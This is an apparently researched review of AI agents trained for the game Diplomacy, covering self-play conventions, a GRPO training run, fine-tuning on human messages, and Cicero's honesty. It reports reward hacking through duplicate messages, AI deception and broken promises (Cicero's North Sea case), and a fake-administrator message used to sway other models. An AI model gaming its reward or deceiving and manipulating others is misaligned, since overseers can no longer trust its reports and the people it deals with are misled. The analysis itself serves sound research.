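As the lone agent, DORA scores below parity (14.3%) in every row, but six copies of DORA easily beat any single outsider. SearchBot scores only 1.1% against six copies of DORA, so DORA is not simply the weaker agent. The lone player loses in both directions because the other six share a way of playing that it does not.

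The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence that separate training runs can learn incompatible conventions. They used the same method and differed only in their random seeds, so neither should be much stronger, yet each scores far below parity among copies of the other. When armies in Burgundy and the Ruhr attack Munich together, either can move while the other supports it, and both arrangements work equally well. But if a player's partners always expect the Burgundy army to move, the player wastes its support by backing the one in the Ruhr. Over many turns, each run settles on its own conventions for such choices, and these conventions have nothing to do with skill.

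Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play from scratch may not be enough for superhuman play in the seven-player game. HumanDNVI-NPU shows that the starting point makes a large difference. Its best results came from never updating the human-trained network that suggested its actions during training games, and from stopping training early. Trained this way, it scored two and a half times parity against SearchBot, which plays in a human-like way. It did very poorly against DORA, and DORA did equally poorly against it.

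A language model such as Qwen3-14B doesn't start from scratch, and GRPO's penalty keeps it near its starting point. That should protect it from conventions as strange as DORA's, at least for a while. But a general model holds too often and orders many void supports, so staying near that starting point doesn't keep it close to human play. A stronger penalty would preserve those faults, while a weaker one would let the model develop its own conventions, especially in self-play.

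A high score against DumbBot would not reveal such a drift, because DumbBot follows fixed rules, not human conventions. A better test would be to play the model, before and after training, against six copies of DipNet, which is more human-like. DipNet's code is public, and the result could be compared with DipLLM's 29.4%.

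## Training runs by reinforcement learning with messages

Glickenhaus's model only had to give orders. In full-press Diplomacy, a model also writes messages to the other players, and the reward that improves its moves also shapes those messages. The most detailed public record of such a training run comes from Good Start Labs, a company that builds games for training AI models. In December 2025 it used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to play France. The company published the trained model under the name GoodStartLabs, with a model card that lists the settings, the reward and the results at several points in the run.

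### The run of December 2025

The team trained a rank-32 LoRA on top of the general model, without first training it on human games or search output. All six opponents were copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast that did not learn during the run.

The model plays through 12 tools, which let it look up the board and the legal orders, consult the rulebook, send and read messages, submit its orders, and keep a private diary. Each piece of text it writes, along with any tools it calls, counts as one turn, and it has at most 40 turns per phase. A game stops after ten phases, including retreats and winter adjustments. That covers only about three game years, compared with eight in Cicero's league games, so an outright win is practically out of reach.

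Each update used 128 games, in eight groups of 16. The run stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates, which took 95 hours and 3,184 games. The card does not give a reason for stopping. Glickenhaus's model collapsed after about 30 updates, so 25 updates are too few to tell whether this set-up would have stayed stable.

Yan and colleagues analysed two runs with the same model, training settings, and rewards for centres and messages. The model improved in only one of them. The card's run may well be the successful one, but neither source identifies it as such. The version of GRPO they describe does not divide by the standard deviation, a step that is one possible cause of the collapse in Glickenhaus's run, and it has no penalty for drifting from the original model. They put the overall cost of training at about $30,000.

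### What the reward pays for

The reward for one game is

the sum over all phases of [change in centres + 0.2 × (centres − 3)]
+ 0.02 × messages sent in movement phases
− 0.05 × messages sent in retreat and adjustment phases
− 0.1 × malformed tool calls
− 0.5 if the game's text grows too long

If France takes Spain in the autumn of 1901, normally the second phase, it earns 1 point at once and 0.2 for that phase and each of the eight that follow, or 2.8 in total. Taking Spain in the autumn of 1903 earns 1.6. The reward does not depend on how strong the other players are, so with five centres France earns the same whether its strongest rival has six or twelve. Its sum-of-squares score would be lower if the rival had twelve.

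Over the run, the average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01 and the number of centres from 3.93 to 4.87. If the centres were counted at the end of the game, their number limits how much of the reward can have come from territory. Each centre beyond the first three earns 1 point once and at most 0.2 in each of ten phases, for a total of at most 3 points. The fourth and fifth columns below apply that limit to the card's figures.

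| Update | Reward | Centres | Most that centres could pay | Remainder | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 2.79 | – | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 3.87 | 0.52 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 5.04 | 0.96 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 5.43 | 0.99 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 5.61 | 1.40 | 221 |

Messages are the only other source of positive reward, so by the last update they must have contributed at least 1.40 points, which takes 70 messages per game. This estimate would be too high if France often held more centres in the middle of a game than at the end.

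The model used 104 more turns per game at the end of training than at the start. If each extra turn had been one rewarded message, messages would account for 2.1 of the 4.8 points gained, or 43%. This is only a rough ceiling, and the true share could be higher, because one turn can contain several tool calls and the model may have switched some of its original 117 turns to messages.

The reward gain late in the run seems the least likely to come from better Diplomacy play. Between updates 18 and 24, the reward rose by 0.59 while the centre count rose by 0.06, which accounts for at most 0.18 of the gain. Taking the same centres earlier in the game or making fewer malformed tool calls would also raise the reward, but the simplest explanation is that the model sent more messages.

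The gain in territory is still progress on the training task. Seven players who divide 34 centres equally hold 4.86 each, so France's share went from clearly below equal to almost exactly equal. This is modest for France, which can usually take Spain and Portugal early without a fight. Much of the gain could come from learning to do so.

### No test outside the training games

According to the card, the run had no held-out evaluator, so all of these figures come from games the model trained on. A held-out test would use games kept apart from training, ideally with different opponents. Without one, we can't tell whether the model improved at Diplomacy in general or only at playing three-year games as France against Grok-4-fast.

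Such a test would have been cheap. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, whose test harness the same company helped to build, describes a benchmark in which a model plays France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, up to 1925. Testing one model cost between $15 and $250. The paper evaluates Qwen3-235B without training, so the company could have run the same games with the trained weights. Games to 1925 would also have shown whether a model trained on three-year games could keep what it had taken.

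### Duplicate messages

The message reward was probably meant to encourage negotiation, since a model that never writes to its neighbours can't learn to make alliances. But the reward is the same for a careful proposal and a repeated greeting. It is also far more dependable than the reward for taking a centre, because the model gets 0.02 for every message, while whether it takes Belgium depends on what England and Germany order. When GRPO compares 16 games that end with similar territory, a game with 50 more messages scores one point higher.

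With one message per turn, a model that filled every movement phase with messages could earn about 5 points, almost as much as the reward for centres could have been by the end of the run. The limit on text per game encourages the model to keep those messages short.

The model began to repeat itself. Yan and colleagues had a different model, Gemma, read the transcripts, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training. Their post on this work, *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), reports features for excessive and duplicate messages, confirms them with a plain text search, and calls the behaviour reward hacking. The post gives the reward as 0.2 per message, probably by mistake, since the paper and the model card both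 give 0.02.

The model also wrote more duplicate diary entries, although these brought no reward. GRPO gives everything the model writes in a game the same credit, so rewarding repeated messages could easily lead it to repeat diary entries too. A more careful reward would count only messages that differ from earlier ones, or only the first few in each phase.

Some features of negotiating style in the transcripts also changed reliably during training, including dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", asking questions to gather information, and speaking as Napoleon. Yan and colleagues added the ten features that performed best in their tests to the untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose by 14.2% over 20 games. If that result holds up in more games, a few lines of instructions can reproduce a small part of what training achieved, with almost no extra computation.

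### What the reward could do to honesty

The reward does not depend on whether a message is true. A lie and an honest message both earn 0.02, so the incentive to lie comes from the reward for supply centres. Suppose France promises Germany to stay out of Burgundy while planning to move there, and takes Munich a year later as a result. The promise earns 0.02, and Munich earns at least 1.6 if France captures it by autumn 1903. France would receive the same reward if Germany had agreed to the move.

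Deception is less risky in this set-up than it would be among people. A game ends after about three game years, so the victim of a late betrayal has little time to respond. The opponents are frozen and start every game with no memory of the last one, so a trick that works on Grok-4-fast keeps working for the whole run. Six people who were lied to by the same player 3,000 times would stop trusting that player.

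There is some evidence that language models are easy to deceive in this game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes an experiment in which a model played Turkey and had one round of messages to win over the other six powers, all of which regarded it as an enemy. The researchers told it which method of persuasion to use and ran each method 20 times. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness and empathy. A message posing as an administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these and shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far. Copies of Mistral-Small, a fairly small model, played all six of those powers, so Grok-4-fast may be harder to fool. But reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever works on the opponents it trains against, and a fake command that makes an opponent hand over a centre would earn as much reward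 as a good alliance.

Honest commitments may also weaken a model's play. When the same researchers removed messages from the game, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their score. With messages, its lead was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They hypothesise that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its friends, though they compared only two models. If they are right, training with a reward for centres would remove that reluctance.

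The card reports no measure of lying, and Yan and colleagues come closest to one. They had a language model read summaries of the transcripts and suggest how the agent's behaviour had changed. It suggested, among other things, that the agent proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. To test each suggestion, they gave other models one short extract from early in training and one from late, and checked whether knowing the suggestion helped them tell which was which. The suggestion about secret attacks did not help significantly (p = 0.65).

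Each extract had only 250 tokens, a few paragraphs at most. A pact may appear in a message and the planned attack in a diary entry many turns later, so few extracts would contain both. The test could therefore easily miss a real increase in lying, but it also gives no support to the claim that lying increased.

Yan and colleagues' transcripts of 6,400 games contain the agent's messages, private reasoning, diary and final orders. The reasoning and diary are imperfect records of its plans, but counting the contradictions between France's messages and its private notes in the first and last updates would show whether such contradictions became more common.

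### Pledges that a program can check

Part of the difficulty is that promises in ordinary language are vague. If France writes that it "has no quarrel with Germany this year", a program can't easily decide whether an army in Burgundy breaks the promise. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online league in which seven AI agents play Diplomacy, offers a way around this problem.

Before each spring and autumn movement phase, every agent writes one public broadcast and up to six private letters. It may attach a formal pledge to these messages, such as a promise to keep peace, stay out of a certain province, or support another player. When an agent breaks a pledge, the game records a stab and marks it on the map. Apart from two simple scripted players, the agents are all copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, and differ only in the instructions their owners write. The league does not train any model's weights,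 but Good Start Labs could add the same kind of pledge to its environment as another tool.

A stab is a broken promise, which is not the same as a lie. As in the Munich example, a record of stabs would include a pledge that Italy made sincerely but later dropped, and omit one that it made insincerely but happened to keep. Softmax gives every agent private notes, which could supply part of the missing evidence, namely what the agent planned when it made the pledge.

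Pledges are also voluntary, so an agent could lie freely in its letters, never attach a pledge, and still have a clean record. Researchers should therefore report how many pledges an agent makes as well as the share it breaks.

This measure would be practical for the Good Start Labs run. If the untrained model broke 20% of its pledges, detecting a rise to 30% with 80% probability would take about 300 pledges each from the start and end of the run, or somewhat more because pledges within one game are correlated. One update has 128 games, so three pledges per game would be about enough.

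It would be wise to record stabs without putting them in the reward, at least at first. If every stab lowered the reward, the model could avoid the penalty by keeping its word, but also by making no pledges or only empty ones, such as a French promise to stay out of Ankara.

### Does Diplomacy training improve other skills?

Good Start Labs trained Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that this made the model over 10% better at other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. The trained model also did better on Tau2, which tests how AI agents handle customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as equipment monitoring.

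Duffy is co-founder and chief executive of the company, which has a direct interest in the result. Its business is producing training data for leading AI laboratories, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). Every, a media company, created Duffy's company and published his article. Duffy writes that the AI developer Arcee already uses the Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models.

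The article shows the gains in a graph, but the text gives no scores, number of test runs or margin of error. It also doesn't specify whether "over 10 percent" is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. Starting from 40%, the first would mean a rise to above 44% and the second a rise to above 50%.

Even if the gains are real, negotiation may not have caused them. Over thousands of games, the model also practiced calling tools correctly in long exchanges, with a penalty for each malformed call, and customer-support agents need the same skill. Training the same model with the same tools on a task without negotiation would separate the two explanations.

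*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study, makes some transfer from games plausible. It trained small language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a short negotiation game, and measured their average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning not used in training. For comparison, it also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

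| Model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but only the first three gained much. These are base models, with little or no training in following instructions or solving problems. The last two had already had such training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Good Start Labs started from Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which has also had such training, so SPIRAL gives little reason to expect a gain of ten points.

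In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained a model against a frozen opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play and then levelled off. They conclude that the model was learning to exploit one opponent. Good Start Labs' run, which also used frozen opponents, risks the same problem, although 25 updates may be too few for it to appear.

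The results for negotiation are less encouraging. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the 4B base model won 15.6% of the short negotiation games before training and 33.2% after self-play on all three games. The instruction-following version won 46.2% without any game training, so training on game reward improved bargaining less than general training did. Across six games, the self-play model had a slightly higher average win rate than the instruction-following version, 59.5% to 57.6%. All of these games have two players, so they don't involve the alliances that make Diplomacy difficult.

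### No match against Cicero or people

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test, against Cicero or people, of a general language model trained by reinforcement learning for full-press Diplomacy. DipLLM has played Cicero, but without messages, and Good Start Labs' figures come from games in which Grok-4-fast was the only opponent.

The missing match against Cicero is technically possible, since the trained weights are public, the model card points to the environment's code, and Meta's repository holds Cicero's model files. The trained model could play France against six copies of Cicero, and repeating the games with untrained Qwen3-235B would show what the training added. The games would have to run well past 1903. Because the model has trained only as France, they would not show much about its strength as the other six powers. Cicero learned to write messages from human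 conversations, so it might respond badly to a partner that sends the same message ten times.

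## Message studies of models fine-tuned on human negotiation

Good Start Labs rewarded its model for every message, and the model learned to repeat itself. Training on messages that people wrote does not create this incentive. In December 2025, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this approach on three general language models. They measured how people negotiate on webDiplomacy, fine-tuned the models on some of those people's messages, and checked whether the models' style became more human.

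### Eight tactics and an automatic judge

The study counts eight negotiation tactics. Three concern the game: discussing moves, giving reasons for them, and sharing information about other players. The other five concern the players' relationship: building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and sharing personal thoughts. One message can use several. For example, Italy might write to France, "Sorry about last spring. I'll support you into Munich, since Russia tells me Germany is sending its army east." That message contains an apology, a move, a reason, and information about other players.

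Crowd workers had labelled such messages before, but inconsistently. Three members of the team therefore labelled 128 messages and tested whether a small language model could reproduce their labels. The messages came from human games that Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected for *It Takes Two to Lie*, a study of deception. The best results came from Qwen3-8B with full instructions and examples in its prompt. Its agreement with the experts was moderate on average, and better than that of the crowd workers.

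The team measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The three experts reached 0.678 among themselves. AC1 suits rare labels better than kappa statistics do, but it can give a poor judge a high score. If 5% of messages contain an apology, a judge that never finds one agrees with the experts 95% of the time and gets an AC1 of about 0.95 but a kappa of 0. Apologies and compliments are rare in the data and are among the tactics with the highest agreement.

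The published examples are a further reason for doubt. Li and colleagues print six messages by language models with their labels. Three have the apology label, but none of those three expresses regret. One only expresses hope that the game is going well and mentions a concern about the Balkans.

### Tactics and supply-centre gains

Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B label the messages of 4,000 webDiplomacy games. The site's administrator had picked games with at least four experienced players and no missed turns. For each player, the team compared how much they used a tactic with how many centres they gained or lost that year.

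| Tactic | Correlation with gains | Coefficient in a regression that includes length |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 0.24 | +0.54 |
| Rapport | 0.20 | +0.41 |
| Information about others | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliments | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Talk about moves has the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, but accounts for only about 6% of their variation. All eight correlations are positive, partly because players who write more use more of every tactic. Once the regression includes message length, only rapport and talk about moves keep clearly positive coefficients.

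In Li and colleagues' regression, reasoning, the only tactic they class as logic, has a negative coefficient, and rapport, which they class as emotional, has the second-highest. These results don't fit their conclusion that appeals to logic and credibility work best and that players are sceptical of emotional ones.

The correlations don't show that any tactic causes gains. A player who can take Belgium this autumn has a move to discuss and a centre to gain, so talk about moves would correlate with gains even if no message changed anyone's orders. Comparing players with equal numbers of centres removes some of this problem. Among players with five centres, eventual winners negotiated more than losers (20.0 against 12.5 on the study's yearly count). But these players can still have very different prospects, and one with more willing allies has more people to write to.

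Two exchanges in the appendix are more direct evidence, because the team compared the messages with the next orders. In one, Turkey admits that it betrayed Russia earlier, proposes an alliance and suggests attacks on Moscow and Warsaw. Russia makes both attacks, and Turkey supports the one on Moscow. The messages probably influenced the orders in these two cases, although Li and colleagues chose them as examples of success.

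### Fine-tuning on players who were gaining centres

The team trained only on messages from phases in which a player's centre count rose. This left 18,420 turns of dialogue, about one for every 700 messages used to train Cicero's dialogue model. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Magistral (a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral), and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1.

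In each training example, the input is one player's message and the output is the other player's reply. The team applied LoRA to all layers, with a learning rate of 0.00001 that warmed up over 100 steps and then declined. Four GPUs each processed four examples at a time, accumulating gradients over eight batches before each update. A run took 20 to 24 hours.

The training was light. Each update used 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 examples. The team set aside 10% of the data for validation, so one pass through the rest takes about 130 updates. The team apparently ran three passes, or about 390 updates, and the warm-up covered a quarter of them. The learning rate was a twentieth of the one Xu and colleagues used for DipLLM. One would expect small changes in style from these settings.

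#### Measuring the distance from human style

To test the models, the team sampled 1,000 negotiation phases and had each model reply to the partner's last message. The prompt included the board, the previous orders and the conversation. For each tactic, a reply scored 1 if it used the tactic and 0 if it didn't, divided by the number of sentences. Averaging over all phases gives eight numbers for each model, m, and eight for the human players, h. Two measures then compare them:

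L2 distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₈ − h₈)²]

cosine distance = 1 − (m · h) / (|m| × |h|)

Suppose people score 0.4 for moves and 0.2 for rapport, while a model scores 0.2 and 0.1. The L2 distance is 0.22, but the cosine distance is zero because the model uses the two tactics in the same proportion. The model could get these scores by spreading the same content over twice as many sentences, so a change in L2 distance may reflect only a change in length.

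Both measures also leave out timing. If people apologise in one message out of ten, mostly after breaking a promise, a model that apologises at the same rate but at random would match them perfectly on that tactic.

#### Results before and after training

Before training, Magistral was closest to the human profile and the R1-distilled model was farthest from it, especially in how it talked about moves and shared information. Training reduced the cosine distance by 2.2% for the R1-distilled model and by 0.7% for Magistral. Across the models, rapport, compliments and apologies moved closest to human levels, while gaps remained in reassurance and personal thoughts. The progress on apologies is the least certain because of the mislabelled examples.

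Li and colleagues also counted words with LIWC, a program that sorts words into psychological categories. This check doesn't depend on the judge.

| Model | Type of words | People | Before | After | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Emotional | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.138 | No clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.270 | Closer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.317 | 0.455 | 0.438 | Closer |
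| Magistral 24B | Emotional | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.156 | Closer |
| Magistral 24B | Reasoning | 0.253 | 0.181 | 0.176 | Farther |
| Magistral 24B | Social | 0.317 | 0.505 | 0.513 | Farther |
| R1-distilled 8B | Emotional | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.206 | No clear change |
| R1-distilled 8B | Reasoning | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.185 | Closer |
| R1-distilled 8B | Social | 0.317 | 0.630 | 0.642 | Farther |

All seven statistically significant changes are small. Four are towards human usage and three are away from it. After training, the models still used between 1.4 and 2 times as many social words as people did. The caption includes an unexplained note that the values were "swapped between Base and LoRA". If that swap was a mistake, the direction of every change in the table reverses.

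Messages that sound more human can still propose impossible moves. Li and colleagues credit the R1-distilled model with clearer plans after training and mention its proposal to coordinate on Moscow and St Petersburg. In that message, the model offers to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. Neither pair of regions is adjacent, and Moscow has no coast for a convoy to reach. The training format may contribute to such errors, because the published training example contains only the partner's message and the reply. The model therefore learns how people phrase a plan without information about the board position that made the plan reasonable.

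The fine-tuned models never played a game of Diplomacy, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation, so the study provides no evidence that fine-tuning on human messages brings a general model closer to Cicero's strength.

### What players marked as lies

The eight tactics don't separate true messages from false ones. Italy's promise to support France into Munich counts as talk about moves whether or not Italy means it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) gives an example of a lie that counts as an apology, in which a player breaks a commitment and then falsely claims to have typed the order wrong, adding "sorry!"

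*It Takes Two to Lie* provides labels for actual and suspected lies, which the eight tactics leave out and ordinary game records lack. Peskov and colleagues gathered 17,289 messages from 12 games with 84 players in total, and each game lasted over a month. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they thought it was one.

*PU-Lie* (2025), which uses the data to train lie detectors, reports that about 4.5% of the messages are lies. That is around 780 messages, or nine lies per player per game, so lying is normal over a whole game even though few messages are lies. Lies are also hard to catch, because a recipient who believed every message would be right about 95% of the time without noticing any of them.

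The share of lies depends on which messages one counts. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) drew 1,000 messages from the same data to test a detector, and 80 of them were lies. The labels rely on players reporting their own lies, and people who know they must label every message may lie less than usual.

Only some of these lies concern orders. *Should I Trust You?* sorts them by type and finds that deceptive moves make up less than 1.7% of all messages, which is under 40% of the lies if 4.5% of all messages are lies. In one of the others, quoted in *PU-Lie*, Italy asks whether the two players are friends and insists that it has told the truth all game. Li and colleagues' judge would probably count this message as rapport.

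Li and colleagues could have looked for such patterns directly. Their version of the data has 11,366 messages with tactic labels, and about 500 of these would be lies at the same rate. Comparing the tactics in lies with those in honest messages would show whether a model that learns to reassure people also learns to sound like a liar.

### What a model learns by imitating these messages

A model that copied human messages perfectly would also copy the lies, in about the same proportion. Whether the messages would be false when the model sent them depends on how it chooses its orders, because the same sentence can be honest from one player and a lie from another.

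Suppose France asks Italy for support in 100 similar positions. In 80 of them, Italy plans to support France, says so and does it. In the other 20, Italy plans to hold, but it promises support anyway in 10 of them. A model trained on these games could choose its orders after reading its own messages, as a general model normally does, or a separate program could choose the orders without seeing the messages.

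| | People | Model that reads its own messages | Orders chosen separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises support and gives it | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Promises support and holds | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Makes no promise but gives support | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Makes no promise and holds | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The model that takes its own messages as input when choosing orders breaks its promises as often as people do. When orders are chosen separately from messages, the number of false promises nearly doubles, although no part of the system plans to deceive anyone. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, who studied Cicero's games with people, similarly criticizes Cicero's messages for repeating what Diplomacy players have said before and not reflecting what it is doing.

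Giving the model its plan before it writes, as Cicero's planner does, solves the problem of mismatched orders but can make lying deliberate. In the example, people who plan a hold order promise support half the time. A model trained on these messages and the senders' real plans will learn to do the same. Cicero's builders tried to prevent this by removing turns that looked dishonest.

Li and colleagues describe no such step, and their selection of messages could have the opposite effect. If France lies to Germany and takes Munich as a result, France has gained a centre, so its messages qualify for training. Germany's honest replies qualify only if Germany gained a centre elsewhere. Keeping only successful phases may therefore raise the share of successful lies in the training data, but nobody has measured by how much.

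The labelled data would allow a cleaner experiment. Removing the lies from the 17,289 messages leaves about 16,500, nearly as many as Li and colleagues used. A team could train one copy of a model on all the messages and another on only the honest ones, giving both the sender's orders, which the dataset includes, as a stand-in for the plan. It could then have both play full games and record their plans before each message. If the second copy lied less and scored about as well, filtering human data would be an easy way to make a negotiating model more honest.

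## Games with people and the honesty of Cicero

Cicero is still the only agent with a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy whose honesty researchers have studied at length in games with people. Its record is therefore the standard for later agents, although researchers disagree about how good it is. The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on human messages never played a game, so nobody knows whether they would keep a promise in one.

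### How Cicero's builders dealt with lies

A language model that learns from people's messages and their real orders also learns to promise support when the plan is to hold. To avoid this, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model, on turns that looked truthful, to infer the orders a conversation implied. They attached these orders to each training message as its plan. Even a false promise of support is then paired with a plan to support, so the language model learns to write messages that match the plan. On a small test set, the inferred plan matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

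In play, the planner's own orders replaced the inferred ones, but they constrain only some of what Cicero says. The plan covers only the orders of Cicero and the recipient of the message. The planner supplies these orders for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplies them for later turns. An offer to support Italy this spring therefore reflects the planner's orders, but when Cicero promises to leave Piedmont alone in the autumn, passes on a rumour about Russia or explains what it did last year, it writes what a person might have written in its place.

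The team did not spell out these limits in its public claims. Meta's page presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, said that Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents.

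### Twenty-four games with people who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested these claims in 24 games, with more than 200 hours of human play. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, so people held 69 seats in total and Cicero 99. Players had ten minutes to negotiate in each of the 14 or so movement turns. Unlike Meta's team, the researchers told the players beforehand that they would face a program.

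#### Turning messages into commitments

To check promises automatically, the team turned messages into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that writes the meaning of a sentence as a graph of actions and participants. Annotators went through 8,878 utterances from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected, and found no game action in about half of them. The team then trained a parser on the annotations. Training raised the overlap between its graphs and the annotators' from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, but the parser still made many errors.

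Suppose England writes to Germany, "I will support you into Sweden." The parser turns this into an order for the English fleet in Norway. If that order is not among England's final orders, the program counts a broken commitment. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as promising the proposed order.

To measure persuasion, the team also had people enter provisional orders before negotiations began and logged Cicero's planned orders. A suggestion counts as successful if the recipient gives the suggested order and had not planned it at the start. The recipient may have changed its orders for another reason, so this measure probably overstates persuasion for all players.

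#### Winning

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if the people had been just as good. With equal skill, it would win 20 or more games in only about one of a hundred such series. Cicero was clearly the stronger player, but its win rate of over 80% makes the difference look larger than it was.

The gap between Cicero and people varied by power. Cicero averaged 4.1 centres as Italy, compared with 3.9 for people, and 7.9 as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people. These averages come from few games. For example, only five people played England.

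Messages contributed little to this strength, at least among copies of Cicero. The team ran 180 games in which three of the seven copies could send messages. In each game, those three sent either normal messages, only the game actions from those messages, or random messages from old games. The kind of message made no significant difference to the number of centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. These games therefore do not support Goff's view that honesty makes Cicero stronger, though people may respond to honesty where copies of Cicero do not.

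#### Deception and persuasion

In the games with people, every person marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

| From | To | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken commitments | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
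| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | – | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | – | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. The paper reports rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, not six times.

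The human players also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message. Their suspicions are poor evidence of whether it lied, because recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. Marking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three.

Cicero broke commitments about half as often per message as people did, but it wrote almost twice as many messages, about 205 per seat compared with 107. Over a whole game, Cicero and people therefore broke a similar number of commitments per seat, about 1.3 and 1.4 respectively.

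The counts are rough. When experts checked 4,792 messages, the program had flagged 39, 20 of them correctly, and missed eight others. It also looks only for specific orders, so it cannot detect a false offer of alliance, as in one exchange where a person playing Italy deceives Cicero by agreeing to work together against Austria.

The experts' labels also show how far lies and broken promises can differ. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent, the senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16 as deceptive. Only three messages were in both groups. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labeled the answer as true, and then moved there. By the sender's own account, this was a broken promise and not a lie.

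People got other people to adopt their suggestions twice as often as Cicero did. Prejudice may explain part of the gap, because the players knew that a program was at the table and tried to identify it. The paper concludes that they could do so reliably, with a score of 0.81 by the end of the game on a scale that combines missed bots and false accusations. But a player who called everybody a bot would have scored about 0.8, because about two thirds of a person's opponents were copies of Cicero.

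### The dispute over Cicero's deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined logs of Cicero's original games and reached a much harsher verdict, calling it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which does not require intention. The Meta team's earlier defence on Reddit is entirely about intention. Both sides can therefore be right about the same message, and their examples need to be classified one by one.

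#### The North Sea

In one game, Cicero played France and arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

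This is the best candidate for a lie. The sequence is strong evidence but not quite proof, because the planner recalculates after every message and could have dropped the attack and then returned to it. Another explanation is that the promise concerned what France would do on a later turn, for which Cicero had no plan. The claim that Cicero doesn't intentionally lie would then be true only because no part of the system compared the promise with a plan. A person who made such a promise without intending to keep it would be lying, and England was misled either way. Cicero's planned orders at the time of the message would show which explanation is right.

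#### The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia

Playing as France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. On the evidence Park and colleagues give, both are broken promises. Each would be a lie only if Cicero was already planning the attack when it made the agreement.

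When Russia's player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take gains in Turkey and then turn on it. The language model's inputs, as Bakhtin and colleagues list them, include planned orders but no reasons for them. The planner does predict what other players will do, so the answer sounds like a report of its reasoning and may have been correct, but Cicero had no way to check it.

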